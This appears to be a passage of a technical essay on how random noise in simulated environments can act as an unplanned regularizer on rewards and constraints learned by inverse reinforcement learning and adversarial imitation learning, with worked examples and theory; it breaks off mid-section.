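# Environmental noise as an unplanned regularizer of learned rewards and costs

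## Learned objectives, random environments and overfitting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the standard setup, a person specifies the reward function. For many tasks nobody can specify it well, so researchers instead fit it to recordings of an expert at work, people's choices between two outcomes, or labels. A *learned objective* is a reward, cost or constraint function fitted to data in this way, which an agent then optimizes.

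Most of this training takes place in simulators, many of which are random. Designers add the randomness because real motors, sensors and floors are unreliable, or to test how much of it a method can tolerate. In several experiments, the learned objective was stricter or more accurate with moderate noise than with none, but worse with a lot of noise. The noise may have acted as an unplanned *regularizer*, which is anything in training that keeps a fitted function simpler or smoother than the data alone would make it.

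### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). A distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, complete it. In a deterministic environment P puts all its weight on a single next state. A *policy* π(a | s) is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the states and actions along the way form a trajectory. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

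J(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation covers both the environment's randomness and the policy's, so a change in P can change which policy is best even when r stays the same.

A constrained MDP adds a cost function c(s, a) and a budget, which is the upper limit on the expected total cost J(π, c). The constraint is hard if the budget is zero, meaning that no trajectory may break it, and soft if the budget is larger. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give the example of a limit of three units of energy, which can apply to every trip or only to the average over trips. They prefer soft constraints for random environments, where an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

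Suppose a robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. It is given its reward, which is to lose a point for every second under way, but it isn't given the constraint that a rug is off limits because the fringe jams its wheels. It has only thirty recordings of a person steering it to the dock, each time around the rug. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a cartoon of a lion on the shorter of two bridges. The expert takes the longer bridge, and a learner can infer from this apparent waste of time that something must be wrong with the short one. In the robot example, the learned objective is the cost map of the floor that the robot fits to its thirty recordings.

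### Inferring a reward or a constraint

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) takes the reward as known and infers the constraints the expert obeys. Gaurav and colleagues say they make this simplification because it is hard to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both.

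Even so, the answer is not unique. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows three different forbidden regions that explain the same path. "The rug is off limits" fits the thirty recordings, and so does "everything is off limits except these thirty tracks". Researchers usually choose the smallest forbidden set that accounts for the expert's detours, and this preference is already a planned regularizer.

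The form of a learned objective also matters when it is used in a new environment. In an example from the same survey, with one value filled in, the direct route over the rug earns 10, the detour earns 9, and the expert takes the detour. A penalty of 1.5 on the direct route and a ban on it both reproduce the expert's choice perfectly. In a second room, the detour earns only 8. The direct route is worth 8.5 after the penalty, so an agent with the learned penalty drives over the rug, while an agent with the learned ban still takes the detour.

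### The training loop

Most IRL and ICRL methods alternate between the policy and the objective. In the room a round goes as follows.

1. Train a policy on the current objective. At first the cost is zero everywhere, and the robot heads straight for the dock across the rug.
2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's. The robot's tracks cross the rug and the person's never do.
3. Update the objective. The cost goes up where the robot drives and the person does not, and down where the person drives.
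4. Repeat. The next policy perhaps cuts a different corner of the rug, that corner becomes costly in turn, and the rounds go on until the robot's tracks look like the recordings.

Step 3 amounts to fitting a classifier. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the new cost is the function c that maximizes J(π, c) − J(π_E, c), where π is the agent's policy and π_E the expert's. Anwar and colleagues use a neural network ζ(s, a) with outputs between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Each update follows the average gradient of log ζ over the expert's trajectories minus the average over the agent's. This raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes, and the two effects oppose each other where both go. Gaurav and colleagues found that this overlap slows constraint learning, and they give less weight to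 agent runs that already resemble the expert's.

Imitation learning, in which the agent only has to copy the expert, has a close relative of this loop called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. Its classifier is the *discriminator*, trained to tell expert behaviour from the agent's. In the version that *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes, the discriminator outputs the probability D that a state and action came from the expert, and the agent receives −ln(1 − D) as its reward. The better it passes for the expert, the more it earns. (The original GAIL paper had the labels the other way round, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, which is worth knowing when comparing formulas.)

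Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealized form of their loop ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided that only one policy achieves the expert's reward. Their practical algorithm replaces a step that is too hard to compute, so it loses this guarantee. The theorem also covers only behaviour, so the learned cost may still differ from the true one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, list the shortage of accuracy guarantees among ICRL's weaknesses, along with heavy computation, large data requirements and unsafe behaviour during exploration. They avoid exploration by fitting a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and using it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward, which stand in for forbidden behaviour. Methods that keep the loop usually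 run it in a simulator, where the designer can set the amount of randomness.

### How a learned objective overfits

A learned objective overfits when it separates the expert data from the agent data using features that won't distinguish them in other data. Suppose the person made all thirty recordings on one afternoon, at a steady walking pace, from the same few starting points. A classifier could then tell the recordings from the robot's runs by the light, the pace or the starting points, none of which has anything to do with the rug.

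In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. When they added two blocks that were irrelevant to the task, the discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration. It then misclassified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's, scoring them below 0.5, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. As a check, the researchers started the agent's episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the agent from the humans. The same method then performed much better, which is convincing evidence that memorizing the positions had caused the problem.

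The trouble can begin in the first rounds of training, when a beginner's tracks look so different from an expert's that almost any feature separates the two. Żołna and colleagues observe that relevant and spurious features then work equally well. The classifier's loss does not favour the edge of the rug over the jerkiness of the steering. Small samples make this worse. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) judged the 1,024 time steps of agent play behind each discriminator update too few, and the biggest gain in their simpler game came from enlarging that data set. Their simple test for overfitting is to show the discriminator expert play it has not trained on and check whether it rejects more than half.

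An early mistake may also last. If the first cost map accidentally assigns a high cost to half the room, the next policy stays out of that half. If the person never drove there either, no later data will lower the cost.

Other researchers see the main danger at the end of training. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a discriminator that is reliable at first, because only the expert succeeds, but must rely on idiosyncrasies of the demonstrations once the agent succeeds too. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which an agent that matches the expert in everything except a velocity of 1.9 still gets a low reward. The two accounts are compatible, since spurious features are one of several ways to tell the agent from the expert early in training and the only way left late in training. A remedy that works at one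 stage may therefore not help at the other.

Overfitting is a known problem in constraint learning. Anwar and colleagues write that their network "will tend to overfit" when data is limited, and they add a penalty for every departure of ζ from 1, which again favours few constraints.

### Where the randomness enters

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments, sorts disturbances by what they affect (the agent's observations, its actions or the environment's response) and by whether they change at every step or only once per episode. When an objective is learned from data, disturbances can also affect the demonstrations and the labels.

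| Where the noise enters | In the room | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | The wheels slide a few centimetres off course | Every step |
| Actions | The controller carries out a different command from the chosen one | Every step |
| Observations | The position sensor is slightly wrong | Every step |
| Starting states | The robot begins at a random spot | Every episode |
| Parameters (*domain randomization*) | Friction, weight or furniture differ from run to run | Every episode |
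| Demonstrations | The person clips the rug now and then | Once, at recording |
| Labels | A reviewer marks a good run as bad | Once, at labelling |

The first two rows are closer than they look. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of randomized Atari games, write C(ã | a) for the probability that the environment executes action ã when the agent chose a. What the agent then experiences is

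P_noisy(s′ | s, a) = Σ_ã C(ã | a) · P(s′ | s, ã)

and this is simply another transition function. Grid worlds usually have noise of this sort in the form of a *slip probability*, the chance that the agent moves in a random direction instead of the chosen one. From the robot's side a slippery floor and a faulty controller can be the same thing. Sensor noise is different, because the room behaves as before and the robot is merely wrong about where it stands.

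It also matters whose data the noise affects, and this can differ between experiments with the same noise level. If the floor is slippery only while the robot trains, the robot's tracks scatter but the person's recordings stay clean, so a classifier can tell them apart more easily. If the person made the recordings on the same slippery floor, both sets scatter and are harder to tell apart.

### What was accidental

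The question comes from a side finding by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They added Gaussian noise to the transitions of simulated robots to test how well constraint learners cope with random environments, and found that two of the methods violated the true constraint less often with a suitable amount of noise. They attributed this to stricter constraint functions. Their highway-driving task was random for the sake of realism. It replays recorded traffic, in which human drivers differ, and each reset picks one of 3,041 scenarios. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses randomness as a test, in a grid world where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of taking its chosen action.

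Researchers added the noise deliberately, for realism or to test robustness, but its effect on the objective was accidental. Other work adds noise for its effect on the objective. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) recommends adding noise to the expert data, especially when there are few examples, because otherwise the discriminator can always tell expert from agent. This difference in purpose affects how much one can conclude. A study of a regularizer would compare it with other regularizers and examine the fitted function, whereas a robustness test varies the noise and records the score, and any explanation of an improvement comes afterwards.

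### A better objective or a better score

The *constraint violation rate* is the share of episodes in which the trained agent breaks the true constraint. The *constraint error* is the mean squared difference between the learned constraint function and the true one. The benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues uses the violation rate and the reward an agent collects before any violation, so it measures the quality of a learned constraint through the behavior of the agent that uses it.

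A violation rate can fall for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In the benchmark's walking-robot task with no added noise, the two methods that never crossed the forbidden line earned rewards of about 28 and 49, while the two that crossed it in 7% and 19% of runs earned about 93 and 127. Reward in this task depends on distance covered, and a robot that covers little distance is less likely to cross the line.

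The forbidden zone may also be too large. Anwar and colleagues took constraints learned with one simulated robot and applied them to two others. Under the constraints from two simpler baseline methods, the new robots committed no violations but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints. The researchers concluded that these baselines had forbidden far too much, although one of them had scored as well as their own method on the original robot.

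Noise can also change the policy's behaviour without changing the learned cost. On a slippery floor, a sensible policy stays further from the rug because one slide near the edge is enough for a violation, even if the cost map is the same. If noise improved the objective, the map should match the true outline of the rug more closely, and a different robot using it should still stay off the rug when the floor is dry.

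## Theory: what noise does to a fitted function

Noise in a simulator can improve a cost map only if it changes the function fitted to the training data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed one way this happens in ordinary curve fitting. He proved that adding a little random noise to a neural network's inputs during training is equivalent to penalizing steep slopes in the function it computes. Intuitively, the noise spreads each data point over a small region in which the target stays the same, so a curve that bends sharply to hit every point no longer fits well.

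### Input noise as a penalty on slope

Take a function f with one input x and fit it by least squares to targets t. Each time an input comes up in training, add a fresh random number ξ to it, with mean zero and variance s², and leave the target alone. For small ξ, a Taylor expansion gives

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ ξ² f″(x)

Put this into the squared error and average over ξ. The terms with a single ξ vanish because its mean is zero, and ξ² becomes s²:

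E[(f(x + ξ) − t)²] ≈ (f(x) − t)² + s² f′(x)² + s² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

The first term is the clean error and the second is the penalty on slope. The third is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out. At the minimum, f(x) differs from the average target at x only by an amount of order s², so the third term averages out to something of order s⁴. (The printed formula has half this coefficient on the third term, which makes no difference to the result.) This leaves

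noisy error ≈ clean error + s² × average of f′(x)²

With several inputs, f′(x)² becomes the squared length of the gradient. Penalties on a function's derivatives are called Tikhonov regularizers, hence the title.

The derivation assumes small noise with mean zero, the same variance on every input and no correlation between inputs. It also assumes a large data set and a function flexible enough to reach the average target. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) get the same penalty by assuming instead that f already passes almost exactly through the training targets. A cost model in its first rounds, with only thirty recordings, may satisfy neither set of conditions. Textbook-style restatements tend to qualify the result. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025), for example, limits the equivalence to "certain conditions".

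A straight line shows the effect without any approximation. Let the inputs be +1 and −1 with targets +1 and −1, so the true slope is 1, and fit f(x) = wx. The clean error is (w − 1)². A line has no curvature, so the noisy error is exactly

(w − 1)² + s² w²

and its minimum is at w = 1/(1 + s²). For s² = 0.25 the fitted slope is 0.8. At this slope the noisy error is 0.20, against 0.25 for the true slope of 1.

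In this example the noise made the fit worse because the clean data were perfect. Noise helps only when the data contain errors. Suppose each of the two targets carries a random error of variance 0.5. The slope fitted without input noise is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.25. With s² = 0.25 the slope is too low on average but varies less, and the expected squared error falls to 0.20. With s² = 1 it rises to 0.31, which is worse than with no noise. The break-even point is about s² = 0.67.

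So moderate noise helps and strong noise hurts even when fitting a line to two data points. The best s² in this example equals the variance of the slope estimate, which shrinks with more data. If smoothing explains the results in constraint learning, the best noise level should fall as researchers supply more demonstrations. Performance that rises and then falls as noise increases is only weak evidence for smoothing, since almost anything that helps in small doses would produce the same pattern.

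### A discriminator needs some overlap

Bishop extends the derivation to classifiers. If φ = ln(D/(1 − D)) is the log-odds of the discriminator's output D, the penalty becomes proportional to D(1 − D) φ′². It is strongest where D is near one half and almost disappears where D is close to 0 or 1.

To see what noise does to a discriminator as a whole, put the expert's data at +1 and the agent's at −1, in equal amounts, each with a Gaussian spread s. The best possible log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

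φ(x) = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2s² = 2x/s²

| Spread s | Slope of the log-odds | D at the agent's position | Width of the zone where D rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | Agent data on the expert's side of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.02 | practically none |
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 2.2 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 20 | 37% |

At s = 0.1 the discriminator is nearly a step function. Under the reward −ln(1 − D), an agent that moves from −1 to −0.5, a quarter of the way to the expert, still gets almost no reward, so trial and error does not reinforce the move. At s = 1 the same move raises the reward from 0.13 to 0.31.

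The cliff also stops the discriminator's training. Each data point changes the log-odds in proportion to the difference between D and the correct label, and that difference is zero once D is 0 on all the agent's data and 1 on all the expert's. A cost model can reach this state within the first few rounds, after which the loss cannot correct any spurious features the model has learned.

Finite data can also leave the position of the boundary undetermined. With s = 0.1 there are no samples near 0, so a boundary at −0.5 or +0.5 separates the data as well as one at 0. In the room, the learned edge of the forbidden area could lie anywhere between the robot's tracks and the person's. At s = 1 the samples fill the gap and the boundary has to be near the middle. No classifier can be right about the 16% of agent data on the wrong side, so the loss stays above zero and the slope stays finite. With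 too much noise, the reward barely distinguishes good behaviour from bad. In the last row of the table, where s = 3, the best discriminator is wrong 37% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### The remedy from generative adversarial networks

Adversarial imitation learning uses the training loop of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. GAN researchers encountered saturation early. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) froze an image generator at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against it each time. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates, even when the images were very good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by five orders of magnitude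 in the best case.

They also proved why. Real and generated images both occupy thin surfaces in the space of all possible images. Unless these surfaces line up exactly, a perfect discriminator exists, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on the data. The situation is probably similar for a robot in a deterministic simulator, since its trajectories also form thin curves once its policy has settled.

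Their proposed remedy is to add continuous noise to the discriminator's inputs. Sønderby, Caballero and colleagues (2016), in *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution*, arrived at the same idea in parallel and called it *instance noise*. They added Gaussian noise to both real and generated images. In their experiments on the ImageNet photo collection, they lowered the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0 during training and could not train the models stably without the noise.

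Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Training of Generative Adversarial Networks through Regularization*, replaced the noise with the penalty it implies. Sampling noise in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels adds a lot of variance, and averaging it out takes many samples. They therefore calculated the average effect of weak noise of variance γ and subtracted it from the discriminator's objective, which the discriminator maximizes:

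(γ/2) × { E_real[(1 − D)² ‖∇φ‖²] + E_generated[D² ‖∇φ‖²] }

For the best possible D, this is the same D(1 − D) weighting that follows from Bishop's classifier formula. Roth and colleagues compare the regularized discriminator to a short-sighted adversary because it can no longer use very fine detail to classify its inputs.

Blurring also harms the generator. In a small experiment on synthetic data, *On-line Adaptative Curriculum Learning for GANs* (2018) reports that white noise on the discriminator's input smoothed its decision boundary and reduced its gradients, but made the generated samples visibly grainier. *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) tries to avoid this by training the discriminator on noisy and noise-free samples together. Arjovsky and Bottou show that the distance between the real and generated distributions is at most the sum of twice the typical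 size of the noise and a term that shrinks as the noisy versions of the two become more alike. Training can reduce only the second term, so getting close to the real distribution also requires reducing the noise.

Unlike instance noise, environmental noise usually lasts until the end of training, as when a simulator has a slippery floor. A GAN's generator also follows the discriminator's gradient directly, while most agents in imitation and constraint learning receive only a number at each step. For these agents, saturation means that all the behaviour they can reach earns the same reward. Overlap should help them too, but we can't tell from the GAN measurements how much it would help a robot. Several imitation learning experiments that deliberately added noise to a discriminator provide better evidence.

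### Coverage

Smoothing affects how the function fits the states in the data. Noise also changes which states get into the data in the first place.

Arjovsky and Bottou give the best discriminator as

D*(x) = p_expert(x) / (p_expert(x) + p_agent(x))

where the p are the densities of the two data sets. In a state that neither the expert nor the agent ever visits, this is zero divided by zero. The network still outputs a number there, but it is an extrapolation, and a later policy or a different robot may rely on it. Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere, as Roth and colleagues point out for their method, and Sønderby and colleagues expect less overfitting from the "wider training distribution".

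Suppose the room is a grid and the robot drives 20 steps along one row. If it slips with probability 0.1, in one of four equally likely directions, it has a 5% chance of leaving the row at each step. The chance of at least one such slip in an episode is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without slips, a robot with a fixed policy never visits the neighbouring rows, so the learned cost there is a guess.

Two things weaken the argument. Agents already explore during training by choosing some actions at random, so the noise adds less coverage than the example suggests, and it adds most of that coverage late in training, when policies are nearly deterministic. The noise also takes agents mainly to nearby states. An agent needs at least three sideways slips to reach a cell three rows away, unless the policy itself heads there.

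More data on a state can make a constraint stricter without making it more accurate. If the robot slides onto the rug, the update rightly raises the cost there. But the update also raises the cost of harmless floor next to the robot's usual track if the robot slides onto it and the person never happened to drive there. With thousands of robot episodes and only thirty recordings, this will happen often.

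### Transition noise is not input noise

In the derivation of the slope penalty, each input receives its own independent noise. In an environment, noise at one step carries over into the next. Baros, Cohen and Reisinger (2025), in *Mean-Field Generalisation Bounds for Learning Controls in Stochastic Environments*, write the dynamics as

X_{t+1} = h_t(X_t, u_t(X_t), Z_{t+1})

where X is the state, u is the policy and Z is the randomness. Each Z goes into the next state and, through it, into every later one.

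If the robot slides 2 cm left or right at random at every step and never corrects its course, it will typically be about 20 cm off after 100 steps. If it corrects half of its error at every step, the typical deviation stays at about 2.3 cm. The spread of the data differs by a factor of almost nine, although the noise level is the same. So the s in the discriminator example depends on the policy and changes as the policy is trained, and the designer of a simulator doesn't choose it directly.

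The targets behave differently as well. With input noise, a data point moves and keeps its target, which is why the function has to be flat around it. A robot that slides onto the rug really is on the rug, where the true cost is different. For a function fitted to true costs, this is simply another correct data point and calls for no flattening. A discriminator's labels, on the other hand, record whose run a state came from and not what the state is like, so for a discriminator the slide does work much like instance noise. But this holds only if the expert slides too. Keep the expert's spread at 0.1 and raise only the agent's to 1, and the best log-odds become

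φ(x) = ln 10 − 50(x − 1)² + ½(x + 1)²

This is positive only between about 0.72 and 1.32. With equal spreads, the discriminator attributed everything above 0 to the expert. Now it attributes a state at 1.5 to the agent, although that state is further from the agent's usual position than the expert is. Noise on the agent's side alone thus narrows the objective to a small range around the demonstrations, which makes it strict but not very accurate. A learner that assumes the wrong amount of randomness in the environment can introduce another bias.

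Transition noise may in one respect be a better regularizer than Gaussian noise added to the inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues note that high-dimensional data usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension, and that Gaussian noise moves points almost perpendicularly off it, so most of the noisy copies are inputs that would never occur. Noise that they confined to the surface improved generalization when the surface was strongly curved and did no harm when it was simple. A simulator with slippery floors makes the robot slide only into positions that its physics allows, so this noise should also stay on the surface. Whether it has the same benefit is an open question.

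Random transitions can also regularize the policy and leave the objective as it was. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan in an inaccurate model of their environment and exploit its errors. They generated random ten-state environments, estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short trajectories, and mixed random actions into the model's transitions before planning. Performance in the true environment was best at intermediate levels of randomness, and the best level fell as the number of trajectories grew. They explain this with a bound:

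loss ≤ (loss from restricting the policies) + 2 × (largest error in the value of any remaining policy)

Randomness makes the first term larger and the second smaller, because a policy whose moves often go wrong cannot depend on fine details of the model. The proof does not depend on where the model's errors lie, so the bound also covers a correct model of the room combined with a flawed learned cost. A robot that plans for slips would then do better without any change to its cost map. This explanation predicts the same rise and fall as smoothing, and the same shift towards less noise with more data, so the agent's scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

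### Noise in the labels

Random errors in the targets do not flatten the function. Bishop splits the squared error into one part that depends on the function and another that is the variance of the targets around their average. Target noise with mean zero increases only the second part, so the best function remains the same. In the straight-line example, the best slope with unlimited data is still 1. With two data points, target noise makes the estimated slope less reliable, and input noise reduced this problem.

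Label noise in a classifier means that some labels are flipped. This limits saturation somewhat, because with 10% of all labels flipped the best D can only lie between 0.1 and 0.9. But the transition between classes remains steep. At s = 0.1, the slope of the log-odds at the midpoint only falls from 200 to 160. Sønderby and colleagues considered flipping only the labels of real images, and objected that this penalizes all candidate classifiers almost equally. Classifiers that separated the data well before still do so about as well as their rivals, but with a higher loss. Label noise, such as a reviewer sometimes marking a good run as bad, therefore can't replace environmental noise, such as a slippery floor.

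### Fresh noise and fixed noise

In Bishop's setting, each input gets new noise every time the network trains on it. If a researcher instead adds noise once, stores the result and trains on it repeatedly, a large enough network can memorize the noise as part of the data.

Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, used linear regression to compare noisy copies redrawn at every pass through the data with copies made once in advance. The redrawn copies acted on average like ridge regularization, a penalty on the squared weights, with a strength proportional to the noise variance. Copies made in advance had a very similar effect when the model had few parameters relative to the data, but with many parameters the model overfitted the stored noise. Hagiwara also found that adding copies can act like a higher learning rate, so an improvement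 from noisy copies isn't always due to smoothing.

Having more stored copies postpones the problem. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, analysed a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. Without noise, it can fit its training data exactly once it has about as many features as data points. With ℓ noisy copies of each point, it needs about ℓ times as many. The equivalence to a ridge penalty holds in the limit of infinitely many copies, although 180 were nearly enough in one of their simulations. (Their analysis relies on a conjecture about random features, which they support with simulations and not with a full proof.)

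The same thing happens along trajectories, with more serious consequences. Reppen and Soner (2020), in *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance*, trained networks to make investment decisions on 100,000 stored random market paths. The networks received only current information as input, but their weights had been fitted to complete paths, so they could recognize a path from its beginning and act on what came next. Baros and colleagues call this information leakage and illustrate it with a strategy trained on a single two-period stock history. In that history, the first price change was followed by a rise, so the strategy invests as much as possible when the same first change occurs again, and it suffers the worst possible loss if the price then falls.

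Reppen and Soner stopped training early to limit the effect, but the network still performed better on the stored paths than on new ones, by 1.5% with 10 random dimensions and by 24% with 100. When they let training continue in 100 dimensions, the network beat the known optimal solution by 30% on the stored paths within 100 to 200 passes, while its results on new paths deteriorated rapidly. If a simulator is available, generating new paths for every batch fixes the problem. Baros and colleagues study cases where the paths are historical records and new ones can't be generated, so they add an explicit regularizer.

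Both of these results concern policies, but a learned objective faces the same risk, mostly from the expert's data. The robot's slides are new in every round, while the slides in the thirty recordings never change. A large discriminator can memorize the person's slides and treat them as the sign of an expert, just as it could memorize the positions of the coloured blocks. The risk also depends on the environment. In the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues, the simulated robots get new noise as they move, which could in principle smooth a cost function, but the highway task reuses a fixed set of recorded scenarios, which a network with enough parameters could memorize.

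## Theory: what random dynamics do to the inferred objective

Smoothing and coverage affect how well a function fits its data, but random dynamics also change the behaviour that the learner has to fit. Drivers keep a greater distance from obstacles on an icy road, so a learner that fits their behaviour perfectly will infer a larger forbidden area than it would on a dry road, even though the obstacles are the same. The inferred objective becomes stricter without any regularization. A separate error arises if the learner has a wrong model of how experts deal with chance, because it then attributes behaviour to the reward when that behaviour was only a response to risk.

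### Failure and unavoidable failure

A vehicle approaches a wall at 4 m/s and can decelerate at up to 2 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) = 16/4 = 4 m to stop, where v is its speed and b its maximum deceleration. At 3 m from the wall, it hasn't crashed yet but certainly will. Control engineers therefore distinguish the *failure set*, here the wall, from its *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided. For this vehicle, the tube is every combination of distance and speed in which the distance is less than v²/4.

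Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube rather than the failure set. If failure means hitting a wall, an expert who avoids only the wall behaves the same as one who avoids the whole tube, because anyone who enters the tube goes on to hit the wall. Demonstrations of safe driving therefore can't show which rule the expert follows.

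The second half of the proof concerns the classifier in the first round of the training loop, when the agent is still unconstrained. Both the agent and the expert maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for acting unpredictably. Thanks to this bonus, the agent visits every state with some positive frequency, and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The best classifier assigns to each state the cost

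c(s) = ln( agent's visiting frequency / expert's visiting frequency )

The cost is infinite inside the tube, where the expert's frequency is zero, and finite everywhere else. One round is enough if the optimization is exact, the frequencies are known and the cost can be any function of the state.

These are strong assumptions. Real experts leave many safe states unvisited, and the classifier cannot distinguish those from the tube. Qadri and colleagues point out that demonstrating several tasks with different starts and goals covers more of the safe states. The proof also leaves out the usual preference for small constraints. Any forbidden set that contains the wall and lies within the tube explains the demonstrations equally well, so a learner that penalizes the set's size strongly enough could infer one closer to the wall.

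### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that has to get past a round obstacle of radius 1. They trained experts that were given the obstacle's location, collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran a constraint learner on the demonstrations. They did this for an agile car, whose controls could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and for a sluggish one with a limit of 0.7. Separately, they calculated each car's true tube on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states.

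The sluggish car's tube was larger, and so was the constraint learned from its demonstrations. Both learned constraints resembled the calculated tubes, and the researchers attribute the errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They think the difference between tube and failure set has gone unnoticed because most constraint-learning experiments use agile systems, for which the two are nearly identical.

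The definition of the tube includes disturbances such as wind, so a state is safe only if the vehicle can avoid failure under the worst sequence of them. In the experiments, the disturbance could push either car by up to 0.6 in each direction. The researchers never varied this limit to test whether learned constraints grow with noise, but their settings suggest that the disturbance mattered. Both cars had a built-in forward speed of 0.6, which even the weaker controls could cancel. Without disturbances, either car could have stopped on the spot, and its tube would have been no larger than the obstacle. The sluggish car needed a wider margin because it could reverse at only 0.1 while the disturbance pushed it at up to 0.6.

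### How the forbidden zone grows with noise

The braking example shows how noise could enlarge a learned constraint. If disturbances can reduce the braking deceleration b by up to d, the vehicle needs a distance of v²/(2(b − d)) to be sure of stopping.

| Braking lost to disturbances | Braking left | Distance needed at 4 m/s | Distance needed at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 4 m | 1 m |
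| 0.4 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² | 5 m | 1.25 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 8 m | 2 m |

A careful expert starts braking earlier in each successive row, and the inferred forbidden zone grows from 4 m to 8 m although the wall has not moved. The learned constraint therefore matches the wall's position less accurately in the last row than in the first. But an agent that obeys it would hit the wall less often if anything went wrong, so its constraint violation rate could fall while the constraint error rises.

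Random noise is usually milder than the worst case. Suppose the disturbance is redrawn at random between −1 and +1 m/s² every tenth of a second. Most of it averages out over the two seconds of braking, so the stopping distance typically varies by only about 0.3 m. An expert who accepts a one-in-a-thousand crash risk would start braking about 5 m from the wall instead of 8 m. If the disturbance is drawn once and lasts for the whole stop, as on a wet road, the same expert needs almost the full 8 m. For the same range of disturbances, noise that changes once per episode should therefore enlarge a learned constraint much more than noise that changes at every step.

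If the agent can slip in any direction, the strict definition becomes unusable, because every cell next to a forbidden one carries some risk, as does every cell next to those, until the tube fills the whole grid. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) avoids this by giving each forbidden state x a tolerance ψ(x). An action is allowed if its probability of leading to x is at most ψ(x). The method also infers the tolerance, choosing the lowest value that rules out none of the demonstrated steps and leaves at least one permitted action in each neighbouring state. In the paper's grid world, the agent slips with probability 0.1 into one of seven unintended directions, so walking past a forbidden cell carries a risk of about 1.4% per step. Such a learner can explain an expert's exposure to risk by a higher tolerance, without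 changing the forbidden set.

It also matters whether the expert or the learner experiences the noise, because the tube in Qadri and colleagues' theorem comes from the expert's dynamics. If the expert drove on a dry road and only the learner trains on a wet one, the demonstrations still come as close as 4 m to the wall, and the inferred zone should stay at 4 m. So this mechanism can explain a stricter constraint only if the demonstrations come from the noisy environment, or from an expert who was preparing for one.

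### Reusing the constraint under other dynamics

In the two-room example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, a learned ban still worked where a learned penalty had become too small. According to the tube result, however, the old dynamics have already determined which states the ban covers.

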